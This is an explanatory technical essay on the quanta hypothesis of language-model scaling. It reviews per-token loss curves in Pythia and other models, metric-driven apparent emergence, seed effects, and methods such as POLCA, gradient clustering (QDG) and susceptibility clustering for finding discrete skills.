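In multitask sparse parity, the loss on each subtask is close to either 0.693 nats or zero, except while a network is learning it. To compare this with ordinary text, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. The research group EleutherAI trained each of these transformers on about 300 billion tokens from a text collection called the Pile. The models have between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the embedding tables.

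### Token losses in the Pythia models

The average loss falls smoothly with model size, but few tokens have a loss near the average. By far the most common loss is almost zero, and the share of these tokens grows as the models get larger. Michaud and colleagues found that it also grows during training, using 143 snapshots of each of the first four models. Tokens with almost no loss add very little to the average. Most of it comes from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the correct token a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024.

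The share of solved tokens grows with model size, as we would expect if larger models had more skills. In the simplest quanta model, however, every token has one of two losses, depending on whether the language model has learned the token's quantum. The distribution of losses should therefore have two peaks, with tokens moving from the high-loss peak to the low-loss peak as models grow, but the Pythia losses have no second peak.

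This is only weak evidence against quanta, because tokens differ in how predictable they can become. A model that has learned French geography can predict the token after "The capital of France is" with near certainty, but dozens of nouns could follow "She walked into the". If the losses before and after learning vary from token to token, the two peaks blur into each other. Following the same token from one model to the next is more informative.

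Michaud and colleagues inspected many of these curves and found that the loss drops at one model size on some tokens, but improves at several sizes on most. Each curve has at most seven points, and neighbouring models differ in size by a factor of about 2.6 on average. A model family could acquire a skill gradually over that range, and the loss would still appear to drop suddenly.

### Explaining smooth curves with many quanta

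If the quanta hypothesis is right, the tokens that improve at several sizes are polygenic. Here is an invented example. A model has to predict "Warsaw" after "Marie Curie was born in", and it learns three things, each at a different size:

| What the model has learned | Probability of "Warsaw" | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 |
| A place name comes next | 1 in 500 | 6.2 |
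| Curie was Polish | 1 in 10 | 2.3 |
| Curie was born in Warsaw | 9 in 10 | 0.1 |

All three steps are discrete, but on a curve with seven points they would look like steady progress.

Polygenic tokens can account for any falling curve, so Michaud worries in his 2026 post that they are epicycles. Epicycles were the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to their models so that they could keep describing the planets' paths with circular motion. The worry is serious because most tokens seem to need the polygenic explanation.

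But the explanation can be tested. Knowing that Curie was Polish should help a model predict many other tokens, so a model that learns this fact should improve on all of them at once. If the loss on each token simply declined smoothly, we would have no reason to expect the same small steps on many tokens at once. Seven model sizes are too few for this test, but researchers can save hundreds of snapshots during a training run.

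### Whether sudden gains come from the metric

The jumps in benchmark scores that helped motivate the quanta hypothesis may have a simpler explanation. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of them come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose a model keeps giving a wrong token a probability of 40.5%, while the probability of the correct token rises from 40% to 41%. The model's first choice is now correct, so its accuracy on this question goes from 0 to 1, although its loss has fallen by only 0.025 nats.

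Tests that require every token of a long answer to be correct exaggerate the effect. In the next table, the odds of a correct token improve tenfold with each increase in scale:

| Odds of the correct token | Probability | Loss (nats) | Chance of ten correct tokens in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.91 | about 0 |
| 1 to 100 | 1% | 4.62 | about 0 |
| 1 to 10 | 9% | 2.40 | about 0 |
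| 1 to 1 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 0.10 | 39% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

The loss falls steadily from the first row onward, but a researcher who saw only the last column would think that the ability had appeared suddenly.

This weakens the case for quanta based on benchmarks, but it can't explain sharp drops in the loss itself. When the odds improve steadily, as in the table, the loss falls from the beginning. If a token's loss stays flat over several model sizes and then drops, the drop must have a different cause.

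A steadily falling loss can also give a false impression of progress. Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options. A small model might give each option a probability of 0.1% because it hasn't learned to answer with one of the listed letters. As models improve, the probability of each option rises, first to 5% and then to 24%. The loss on the correct answer falls from 6.9 to 3.0 to 1.4 nats, but only because the models have learned the format of the question. The correct option becomes more probable than the others only later. To find out when a model learned the answer, we have to compare the probability of the correct option with those of the wrong ones.

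Schaeffer and colleagues didn't explain every jump either. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Schaeffer's group found 8% of the datasets with the most sudden gains in BIG-Bench remained emergent. BIG-Bench is a large collection of tests for language models.

### How much depends on the seed

Sharp drops could also be due to chance. In a 2026 post, Michaud tested this on tokens whose loss dropped sharply once models grew beyond 160 million parameters (counting the embedding tables). On many of these tokens, models trained with other random seeds showed partial progress, so the sharp drop was specific to one run. On a few tokens, the drop still looked discrete.

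We should expect some of this from the way the tokens were chosen. Searching millions of curves for the sharpest drops will mostly turn up tokens on which the smaller model happened to do unusually badly or the larger one unusually well. The test therefore shows that single runs exaggerate the number of monogenic tokens, but it doesn't measure how many there are.

Averaging over seeds can cause the opposite error, making discrete learning look gradual. Suppose a token has a loss of 4 nats in models that lack some skill and 0.1 in models that have it. At three successive model sizes, 10%, 50% and 90% of training runs learn the skill. The average loss falls smoothly from 3.61 to 2.05 to 0.49, although each model's loss is either 4 or 0.1. To distinguish the two kinds of learning, we need to see how the losses are distributed across individual runs.

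Zhao and colleagues did this with hundreds of small transformers. They trained each one to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested it on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at every model size. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, models that had failed and models that had largely succeeded. Larger models were more likely to be in the successful cluster, and this probability mostly rose gradually. If we follow one seed from size to size, we may see a sudden jump or a fairly steady improvement, depending on chance.

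Successful runs also appeared abruptly at a minimum size, which was three layers in one series of models and two attention heads per layer in another. Success became the most common outcome only in much larger models, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

To test whether the choice of metric caused the two clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer. The clusters remained.

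They repeated the experiment with less compute on real language models. They took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and replaced the weights of its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers. They then trained it further on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, using 80 seeds per mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the models scored close to 0% because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more, where 25% is the score expected from guessing among the four options. Above 20%, all 80 models scored about 25% or more. The loss on the answers also had more than one peak at 10%, which was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). With 1.5 billion parameters, every run scored about 25% or more when MMLU made up 10% of the mixture.

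So the discrete skill here is mostly answering in the right format, which the models needed before their knowledge could affect the score.

A third experiment tested whether models learn the English rule for forming questions. To turn "The dog that can't swim can run" into a question, English speakers move the main verb's auxiliary to the front: "Can the dog that can't swim run?" A model could instead learn to move the first auxiliary, which gives "Can't the dog that swim can run?" The questions in the training data fitted both rules. On test sentences where the rules differ, most six-layer models followed the English rule almost perfectly, while some followed the wrong rule just as consistently. Three-layer models formed a single group at around 70%. They seem to have learned a mixture of the two rules, which is hard to describe as having or lacking a quantum.

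These results are good evidence that models learn some skills discretely. They give less support to the claim that a model's size determines which skills it has, since two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can have different skills. The addition and grammar tests also used examples unlike those in training. Zhao and colleagues found that one-layer models trained on a similar counting task were almost perfect at familiar lengths and failed completely at longer ones. The loss on ordinary text might barely differ between a model that has learned a general method and one whose method works only on familiar cases.

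The average training loss had one peak in the Qwen experiment, as we would expect if it covers many skills. This limits what we can learn from the average. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and reports that models with equal pretraining loss did equally well on 12 tasks, regardless of model size. The quanta model predicts this, because models with the same loss should have the same quanta. But if models with very similar losses can either have or lack a particular skill, as in the Qwen runs, the match can only be approximate.

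### Token losses during training

A training run gives a much more detailed curve than a series of model sizes. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) reports that performance improved gradually, if noisily, during training, even on tasks where it jumped suddenly between model sizes. Some of the apparent jumps may therefore come from comparing only a few finished models.

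The loss on single tokens changes less smoothly. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained five models with 124 million parameters from different seeds, saved 222 snapshots of each, and tracked the loss on a million tokens. The loss on many tokens dropped suddenly, and on many it also rose suddenly. Each token's curve was similar between runs, and was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens.

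That figure comes partly from some tokens being easier than others in every run. Timing is a better test of whether models learn in a fixed order. For each token, Chang and colleagues recorded when the loss had fallen halfway from chance to its minimum, and these times correlated at 0.84 between runs. More frequent tokens generally reached that point earlier. The order of learning is thus fairly stable across seeds, as the quanta hypothesis requires, even though Zhao's experiments show that individual skills can depend on luck.

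Chang and colleagues also found that the models' predictions passed through stages. After about 1,000 training steps, they were most similar to simple word frequencies. They then came to resemble the statistics of two-token sequences, then of three, four and five. The prediction of a single token can pass through the same stages as the model takes account of more of the preceding text. Each stage could be a set of quanta, one for every common phrase, or the whole process could be a gradual refinement of the same prediction, and the loss on the token would look much the same either way.

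The rises are hard to explain with the simplest quanta model, in which networks only add skills. *Rho-1* (2024) describes a model with about a billion parameters that was trained further on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. The loss rose on 12% of the test tokens and kept fluctuating on many others. The switch to mathematical text may have caused some of the forgetting, but forgetting also occurred in Chang's models, which had no such switch.

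In June 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, reported the largest study of this kind, with over 110 training runs and models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the main run, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. They fitted the loss on every test token with an S-shaped curve:

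$$\ell(t) \approx \ell_{\text{after}} + \Delta\left[1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(t-\tau)}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the training step, and $\Delta$ is the size of the drop from one plateau to the next. The learning time $\tau$ is the step at which half the drop has happened. The constant $\lambda$ describes how sharp the drop is, and the middle 80% of the drop takes about $4.4/\lambda$ steps. In the examples compared across three seeds, the loss on the same token dropped at similar times.

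The learning times roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. When the drops are short, the average loss falls at a rate approximately equal to the number of tokens learned per step multiplied by the average $\Delta$. For the average loss to fall as $t^{-\beta}$, the number of tokens learned per step must therefore fall as $t^{-(\beta+1)}$. The quanta model also implies a power law. If $\alpha = 0.4$ and learning times are proportional to $1/p_k$, the number of tokens learned per step would fall as $t^{-1.29}$.

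Wang and colleagues reconstructed the slope of the overall loss curve from the learning times and one typical drop, and they conclude that the distribution of learning times produces the scaling law. The reconstruction is not very surprising, because the overall loss is the average of the token losses. If every token has one main drop of similar shape, the learning times and that shape must reproduce the overall curve. The result is still useful because it shows that a single drop of a common shape describes the token losses well enough to reconstruct the slope.

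Fitting an S-shaped curve to a token's loss doesn't show that the token is monogenic, because the curve has only one drop. If the token improves in three steps, the fit will pick out the largest step or blend the steps together. Wang and colleagues say they use the curve to find the main learning event in noisy data, without claiming that learning follows it exactly.

The shape of the drops may be more revealing. In their reconstruction, the loss on tokens learned late falls over as many steps as the loss on tokens learned early. But in the model of Nam and colleagues, a skill that appears ten times later also takes ten times as long to develop. The Domino effect may explain the difference, since the large models were trained with Adam.

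Wang and colleagues also used the learning times to choose training data. They gave more weight to texts with many tokens that the model was about to learn, and the validation loss fell 11% faster. This suggests that the learning times are useful, although the same method could work even if models learned every token gradually.

### Separating the steps within one token

If most tokens depend on several skills, we would like to split a token's loss into a separate curve for each skill. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, attempt this with a method called POLCA. The loss on a token changes during training because the parameters move, and we can divide that movement into parts along perpendicular directions. For a small movement $\Delta\theta$, the change in the loss on token $x$ is approximately

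$$\Delta L(x) \approx \sum_b \langle b, \nabla L(x)\rangle\,\langle b, \Delta\theta\rangle$$

For each direction $b$, the first factor is the slope of the token's loss in that direction, and the second is how far the model moved along it. Suppose the model moves 0.1 along a direction with a slope of −5 and 0.1 along another with a slope of +2. These moves contribute −0.5 and +0.2 to the change in loss, but an ordinary loss curve would show only the total of −0.3.

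The method has three steps:

1. At regular points in training, find the directions along which the slope of the average loss changes fastest. Earlier research suggests that much of the movement in training happens along a small number of such directions.
2. For every token and direction, add up the contributions over time to get a curve. The full method includes a correction for the changing slope, which turns out to be small.
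3. For each direction separately, group the tokens whose curves have similar shapes. The same token can then belong to several groups, one for each skill it depends on.

In their first test, Kangaslahti and colleagues used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They wanted to find the skill of carrying without specifying it in advance. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves recovered the position of each digit but not carrying. In the best group, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, which is about what grouping without regard to carries would give, since random sums carry into the tens digit 45% of the time and into the hundreds digit about half the time. With POLCA, the best group reached 97%. Splitting the movement by individual parameters instead of by POLCA's directions gave 79%.

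The 97% is the score of the best group found along up to 50 directions, so POLCA had more chances to produce a good one. Still, a group made up almost entirely of carries is unlikely to be an accident. It suggests that carrying has its own time course, which the ordinary loss curve doesn't show.

It is less clear whether the model learned to carry *suddenly*. Kangaslahti and colleagues count a group as having a hidden breakthrough if its curves bend most sharply after step 1,000, when the average loss has levelled off. By this measure, 36% of the POLCA groups had one, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. But even a curve that falls gently has a point where it bends most sharply, so the measure mainly shows *when* a group changed. The evidence for sudden learning comes from looking at the curves, some of which have clear steps.

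They then applied the method to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. In one group, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, two groups moved in opposite ways. One contained phrases that rename a noun, as in "Paris, the capital of France", and the other similar phrases that don't, such as items in a list. The same parameter change apparently helped with one construction and hurt the other, at least for a time.

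Such conflicts were common. For an average direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded about half the tokens (2,361 of 5,000 in the addition task and 6,656 of 12,600 in English) because moving along that direction had increased the loss on them. They take this to mean that any one direction is irrelevant to learning many of the examples. It also means that the directions are not separate modules that a model could acquire without affecting unrelated predictions. The researchers acknowledge that a single direction could combine many concepts in superposition, so even a clean step in the loss along it might come from several skills at once.

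## Finding skills by clustering gradients

Loss curves show when a model gets better at predicting a token, but not which parameters are responsible. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues tried to find quanta in a trained model by grouping tokens whose loss gradients point in similar directions, a method they called Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG). If it worked perfectly, each group would contain the tokens that depend on one quantum, and the group's size would show how often the model uses that quantum. Researchers could then check, without relying on scaling exponents, whether these frequencies follow a power law.

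### Why gradients might reveal mechanisms

The gradient of the loss on a single token is zero for any parameter that has no influence on the prediction. If a model predicts two tokens with the same module, both gradients should have large entries for that module's parameters and small ones elsewhere. If it uses different modules, the large entries should be for different parameters. Similar gradients would therefore suggest a shared mechanism, although Michaud and colleagues call this measure crude.

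The usual way to compare the directions of two gradients is their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. We can work it out for a single weight matrix inside the network. Let $a$ be the activations that enter the matrix, and let $\delta$ be the error signal, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each of the matrix's outputs. Each entry of the gradient is one activation multiplied by one entry of the error signal. For two tokens whose losses depend on the matrix at only one position in the text, it follows that

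$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \cos(\delta_1, \delta_2)\,\cos(a_1, a_2)$$

Two factors of 0.9 give a cosine of 0.81, but factors of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09. The gradients are therefore similar if the matrix receives similar activations for both tokens and similar changes to its output would lower both losses. This similarity is a reasonable test of whether the matrix does the same job for both tokens.

However, the error signal also depends on what the correct answer is. It starts at the model's final scores for the tokens in its vocabulary. If the wrong tokens have a total probability of $s$, the entry for the correct token is $-s$, and the entries for the wrong tokens are their probabilities, which add up to $s$. The squares of these probabilities add up to at most $s^2$, so the length of the error signal is at most $\sqrt{2}\,s$. If two predictions have the same correct token, the dot product of their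 error signals is at least $s_1 s_2$, so their cosine is at least 0.5. By a similar calculation, the cosine is at most 0.5 if the correct tokens differ. Neither bound depends on how the model reached its answer, so we should expect gradient clustering to favour groups of tokens with the same answer.

### The algorithm

QDG has six steps:

1. **Choose tokens that the model predicts well.** Michaud and colleagues required a loss below 0.1 nats, which means that the correct token had a probability above 90%. A model that can't predict a token has no mechanism for it to find. They also guessed that tokens with very low losses are more likely to be monogenic.
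2. **Drop tokens that the model could predict by copying.** They removed a token if it and the two tokens before it had already appeared in the same order earlier in the text.
3. **Compute the gradient of the loss on each remaining token.** They used only the weights of the attention layers and of the MLP layers, which are the blocks of neurons between them. They left out the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back again, because those gradients may contain more information about the input and output than about the computation in between.
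4. **Normalise the gradients.** Dividing each gradient by its length leaves only its direction.
5. **Compare every pair of tokens.** The cosine $c$ of two gradients becomes an angular similarity, $1 - \arccos(c)/\pi$, which always lies between 0 and 1.
6. **Group the tokens by spectral clustering.** This algorithm treats the similarities as the strengths of links in a network of tokens. It uses the eigenvectors of a matrix of these links to give each token a short list of coordinates, so that tokens with strong links to each other end up close together. It then divides them into a number of groups that the researcher has chosen beforehand.

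Here is an invented example with three tokens and a model that has only three parameters:

| Token | Gradient | Length | Normalised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | (1, 0, 0) |
| B | (4, 3, 0) | 5 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| C | (0, 0, 5) | 5 | (0, 0, 1) |

The cosine of A and B is 0.8, which gives an angular similarity of about 0.80. C has a cosine of 0 with each of the others, and a similarity of 0.5. With two clusters, the algorithm would put A and B together and leave C alone. B also depends on the second parameter, which A doesn't use, but the clustering discards that information. Unrelated tokens have a similarity of 0.5 rather than 0, so the algorithm has to distinguish groups of related tokens from a high baseline similarity.

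### Clusters in two small models

Michaud and colleagues applied QDG to the smallest of their seven Pythia models. It has 19 million parameters, or 70 million with the embedding tables, so other researchers call it Pythia-70M. Michaud's team clustered 10,000 tokens from the Pile into 400 groups, an average of 25 tokens per group.

One group contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence. The correct tokens were different numbers, but they followed a common rule. Another group contained line breaks in text with a fixed line width, where the model has to keep track of the current line's length. The definition of a quantum suggests skills of this sort, and the algorithm found them without instructions to look for them.

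Most groups, though, consisted of a single repeated token. Michaud and colleagues inspected these groups and found that the tokens in each usually occurred for the same reason. For example, a comma can follow an opening phrase, separate items in a list or come before a quotation, and a group that contained only one of these uses would be more informative than a group that mixed them. They write that many of the groups, but not all, were coherent, and they don't give a proportion.

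They also tried the method on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on simple children's stories, again with 10,000 tokens and 400 groups. This time they accepted any token to which the model gave a probability above 50% (a loss below 1 bit). One group predicted "time" after "Once upon a", which is hardly more than a memorised phrase. Another predicted a comma after phrases like "A few moments later", and a third predicted the quotation mark that begins a character's speech. The most interesting group predicted a noun that the story had already mentioned, such as "door", "letter" or the end of "wagon". The correct token varied within this group, and the model had to select the earlier noun that fitted.

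The groups show that gradients contain information about why a token follows its context. But people can easily find a common theme in 25 snippets of text after an algorithm has grouped them, so a fair test would compare QDG with a simple alternative, such as sorting tokens by their identity and the word before them. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quanta hypothesis partly because researchers can only look for quanta after training, and the results often don't correspond to skills people can interpret.

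### Whether cluster sizes follow a power law

If we sort the groups from largest to smallest and plot size against rank on logarithmic axes, the quanta model predicts a line with a slope of $-(\alpha+1)$. With the Pythia models' parameter exponent of 0.083, the predicted slope is about −1.08.

The group sizes depend on how many groups the researcher asks for, so Michaud and colleagues repeated the clustering with many different numbers of groups. They then measured the slope of the envelope, a line along the outer edge of all the curves. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope was −1.24. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the prediction. They also note that some of the curves don't look like clean power laws.

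An uncertainty of 0.2 is very large here. Slopes between −1.04 and −1.44 correspond to values of $\alpha$ between 0.04 and 0.44. Halving the reducible loss would take about 33 million times as many parameters at the low end of this range and about 5 times as many at the high end. The predicted slope of −1.08 is uncertain too, because it relies on an exponent of 0.083 from a fit without a floor. The corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.35, from a fit that includes a floor, would imply a slope of −1.35, which is slightly closer to the measured slope than −1.08 is.

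Michaud and colleagues tested the method on a network for which they knew the right answer. They trained it on multitask sparse parity with 500 subtasks whose frequencies had a slope of −1.4, and applied QDG to 10,000 examples that the network had learned to solve. Gradients from the same subtask were on average more similar than gradients from different subtasks, so the method picked up the structure of the task. But the slope of the cluster sizes was about −1.1, which would give an estimate of 0.1 for $\alpha$ instead of 0.4.

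This error of 0.3 is almost twice the gap between the slope measured for Pythia, −1.24, and the predicted slope, −1.08. On the parity task, QDG made the distribution look flatter than it was. If it had the same bias on Pythia, the true slope would be even steeper, about −1.54, which is well outside the margin of error around the prediction. We have no good reason to assume that the bias is the same, but without knowing it we can't treat the match as evidence for the quanta model.

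To study the bias, Michaud and colleagues replaced the network with artificial gradients. They created 1,000 subtasks whose sizes followed a power law and gave each a random direction. A token's gradient was its subtask's direction plus random noise. The curves looked most like Pythia's when the gradients had 1,000 dimensions and the noise was twice as strong as the signal. The gradients of two tokens from the same subtask then have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2, compared with 0 for unrelated tokens, give or take about 0.03. When they varied the true slope from −0.8 to −1.5, steeper distributions generally gave steeper envelopes, but the estimates were off by around 0.2.

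The sample was probably also too small. If the predicted power law were exactly right and the model had learned the first 1,000 quanta, a sample of 10,000 tokens that depend on them would contain the 100th quantum about 12 times and the 1,000th about once. If the model had learned more quanta, both numbers would be lower. No algorithm can recognise a group from a single example, so at the far end of the range used to measure the slope, the cluster sizes must depend largely on how spectral clustering divides the leftover tokens.

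A larger sample would still be unrepresentative, because QDG looks only at tokens that the model already predicts almost perfectly, and these contribute very little to the average loss. In the quanta model, a quantum's use frequency includes every token on which it improves the prediction, even those that remain hard to predict. A quantum that reduced the loss on thousands of tokens from 8 bits to 6 would matter a great deal for the scaling law, but it might not appear in any cluster.

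### Shared answers, copying and cost

The copying filter is the clearest sign that QDG confuses similar answers with similar mechanisms. Michaud and colleagues added it partly because copying is so common that it could crowd out other skills. But in early experiments, QDG also had trouble grouping the copied tokens together. Induction heads perform copying, so a method for finding quanta should have found this skill easily.

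The bounds on the error signal suggest a reason. An induction head can copy any token, so two copied tokens usually have different correct answers, and their error signals have little in common. The activations may also differ, since they contain information about the words. Leaving out the gradients of the output table doesn't remove the influence of the answer, because the error signal passes through that table on its way to every earlier layer. If the table contains similar entries for similar tokens, such as different numbers, it may make their error signals more alike, which could explain how numerical sequences ended up in one group.

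A gradient shows how a small change in the weights would improve a prediction, not what produced it. Suppose a module raises the probability of the correct token from 10% to 99.99%. The loss is now so low that small changes to the module barely affect it, so nearly all the entries in the gradient are close to zero. Normalising the gradient scales these tiny numbers up, but its direction depends partly on which wrong tokens share the remaining 0.01%, which may have little to do with the skill.

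QDG assigns each token to only one cluster, so it treats every token as monogenic. Michaud and colleagues call this assumption probably unrealistic, and it conflicts with their own finding that the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes. If a token depends on two quanta, its gradient probably lies between two groups, and the algorithm has to put it in one of them or in a group of its own. Later methods that split up the weights allow several mechanisms per token, as does POLCA, which Kangaslahti and colleagues use to decompose loss curves. On English text, POLCA found several kinds of skill, whereas clustering the ordinary loss curves revealed only the fairly simple skill of finishing nouns that consist of several tokens.

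QDG also can't count quanta. It returns 400 groups if the user asks for 400, whether the model has learned 300 skills or 300,000. Asking for fewer groups merges skills and asking for more splits them, and the gradients alone don't show which number is right.

The method also takes a lot of computation and memory. Comparing 10,000 tokens means comparing about 50 million pairs of gradients, and doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of pairs. For the smallest Pythia model, each gradient has around 19 million entries, so 10,000 of them take up about 760 gigabytes at ordinary precision. The calculation took a few hours on one high-end graphics processor. For the largest of the seven models, a single gradient would take up about 26 gigabytes. Michaud and colleagues describe QDG as neither very principled nor scalable, and expected better methods to replace it.

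### Clusters with more than one mechanism

The next year, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), including Michaud, applied the method to ten times as many tokens. They used the same 70-million-parameter Pythia model but also worked out which parts of it were responsible for each cluster, so their results show whether a cluster corresponds to a single mechanism.

To reduce the computing resources needed, Marks and colleagues compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers, each the sum of a random selection of the gradient's entries, some with their signs reversed. This random projection approximately preserves the angles between gradients and shrinks 100,000 of them to about 12 gigabytes. Spectral clustering was still impractical for so many tokens, so they switched to k-means, a simpler algorithm that assigns each token to the nearest of a set of centres, moves each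 centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats. They also made the copying filter stricter, excluding a token if it and the one token before it had appeared together earlier in the text.

In other runs, Marks and colleagues used spectral clustering on 8,192 tokens but replaced the gradients with other descriptions of what the model does. Some runs compared the model's activations, and others compared indirect effects, which are estimates of how much the prediction would change if one part of the activations were set to zero. An indirect effect is closer to what we want to know than a gradient, because it measures how much a part contributes to a prediction rather than how changing the weights would improve the prediction. Marks and colleagues don't say which description gave the best clusters, and they call evaluating clusters an important open problem.

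They then searched automatically for a circuit for each of thousands of clusters. They broke the model's activations into features and estimated each feature's indirect effect on the tokens in the cluster. The circuit consists of the features with large effects and the connections between them.

They describe two of these circuits in detail. Each cluster seemed to represent a single skill, but both turned out to combine several mechanisms:

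- **Continuing a sequence.** In one cluster, the model predicts the next number in a list, such as "Chapter 4" after "Chapter 3". Some of the features in its circuit are general and increase many different numbers and letters by one. Others are narrow induction features, which recognise that the word "Chapter" came before a "3" the last time it appeared. The model combines the two to get from "3" to "4".
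- **Predicting "to" before a verb.** One mechanism recognises words that "to" can follow immediately, as in "They were excited to". The other recognises an object that comes between the verb and "to", as in "They asked us to". Both affect the output in the last layer, without fully merging before then.

These two cases pose different problems for the quanta hypothesis. The second is a clustering mistake. Its tokens share an answer but rely on different mechanisms, so a better algorithm could in principle separate them into two quanta. In the sequence cluster, the model needs both mechanisms for the same token, so the tokens are polygenic and splitting the cluster would not help. The induction features must also be useful elsewhere, since recognising what followed a word last time helps with plain copying. Continuing a number sequence was one of the most convincing skills that QDG had found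 in 2023, but at least in this model it isn't a single quantum.

The copying filter did not prevent this because it removes tokens whose *answer* the model could copy. The model can still use induction to retrieve the 3 that the answer 4 depends on.

### Clustering by susceptibility

Researchers at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, group tokens by how the model responds to changes in its weights. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compares this to spectroscopy, in which scientists infer a material's structure from how it responds to light. The method samples many slightly altered versions of a trained model, favouring those with a low loss. For each attention head, it measures how closely changes in the head's behaviour go together with changes in the loss on a given token, relative to the average loss. This measure is called the token's susceptibility for that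 head. The method therefore describes each token with one number per head, a far shorter list than a gradient with millions of entries.

The connection to QDG is easiest to see when the changes to the weights are very small. The change in a token's loss is then its gradient multiplied by the change in the weights, so tokens with similar gradients respond in similar ways. Gordon and colleagues point out that the two methods would be formally related if there were no flat directions, in which the weights can move without changing the loss. Trained networks have many such directions. A gradient also describes only the slope at one point, while sampling covers a region around it.

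In 2025, the Timaeus group tested the idea on a transformer with 3 million parameters and no MLP layers. The main pattern in the model's susceptibilities linked its induction heads to tokens it could predict by induction. This is an important advantage over gradient clustering, which had failed on these tokens, although the model was tiny.

Gordon and colleagues then moved to Pythia-14M, an even smaller model in the Pythia family. They took 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile, or 780,000 in total, and linked every token to those with the most similar susceptibilities. A good cluster in such a network has many links inside it and few to the outside. Conductance, the share of a group's links that leave the group, is close to 1 for a random selection of tokens and close to 0 for a well-separated cluster. Their clustering algorithm starts from one token, looks for a surrounding group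 with low conductance, removes it and starts again. Unlike QDG, it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance or force every token into a cluster, although the result still depends on the conductance threshold.

The algorithm found 510 clusters. A language model wrote the descriptions, and the researchers checked them. In a random sample of 30 clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens in most cases. Many of the clusters separate different uses of the same token:

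| Token | Uses in separate clusters |
|---|---|
| * | Multiplication; marking text as italic |
| ( | Calling a function, as in f(x); listing options, as in (a) |
| 00 | Minutes in a time; part of a hexadecimal number |
| " | Opening a quotation; closing one |

Other clusters group different tokens with the same role. One contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, and another contains variable names after a multiplication sign. Line breaks in text of limited width also formed a cluster, so this method found the same skill that QDG had found in a different model in 2023.

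As another check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features other researchers had extracted from the activations of Pythia-70M. For 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%), they found a feature that was unusually active on the cluster's tokens. They warn against reading too much into this number. Several features are normally active on each token, while a token can belong to only one cluster, and the features came from a different model than the clusters.

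Some clusters depend on each other. Web pages contain tags such as "<a>" and "</a>", which mark the beginning and end of a link. Gordon and colleagues found separate clusters for the opening bracket, the tag's name, its attributes and the closing tag. Predicting the closing tag requires identifying which tag is open. This dependence fits a hierarchy of skills better than it fits the simplest quanta model, in which quanta are independent.

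It is less clear that a cluster corresponds to a module inside the model. Gordon and colleagues explain their clusters through "modes", which are patterns in the text, and describe quanta as a very similar idea. According to their theory, two tokens have similar susceptibilities if they follow their contexts for similar reasons and the model has learned to respond to those reasons. But a model could respond to hundreds of separate patterns with one large, entangled mechanism. The clusters are therefore good evidence that small models distinguish hundreds of patterns, but much weaker evidence that they contain indivisible modules.

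The cluster sizes can't be used to test the claim about frequency either, because the sample contains equal amounts of text from each of the 13 sources, regardless of how common each source is in the training data. The example clusters in the paper range from 60 tokens (dashes used as separators) to 7,071 (prepositions).

### Larger models

If larger models keep the quanta of smaller ones and add more, they should have the same clusters and additional ones. Gordon and colleagues took the clusters from Pythia-14M and measured their conductance using susceptibilities from larger models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The conductance was well below 1 in every model, so tokens that belong together in the smallest model stay fairly close together in the larger ones. But when they ran the algorithm on the larger models from scratch, it found only 241 to 358 clusters, compared with 510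 in Pythia-14M.

The larger models are unlikely to have fewer skills, since they predict text better. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the method becomes less effective on larger models. Altered versions of a model with more parameters are harder to sample, distances between longer lists of numbers are noisier, and a token that involves many patterns at once doesn't fit neatly into one cluster. We would expect the last of these problems if tokens become more polygenic as models grow.

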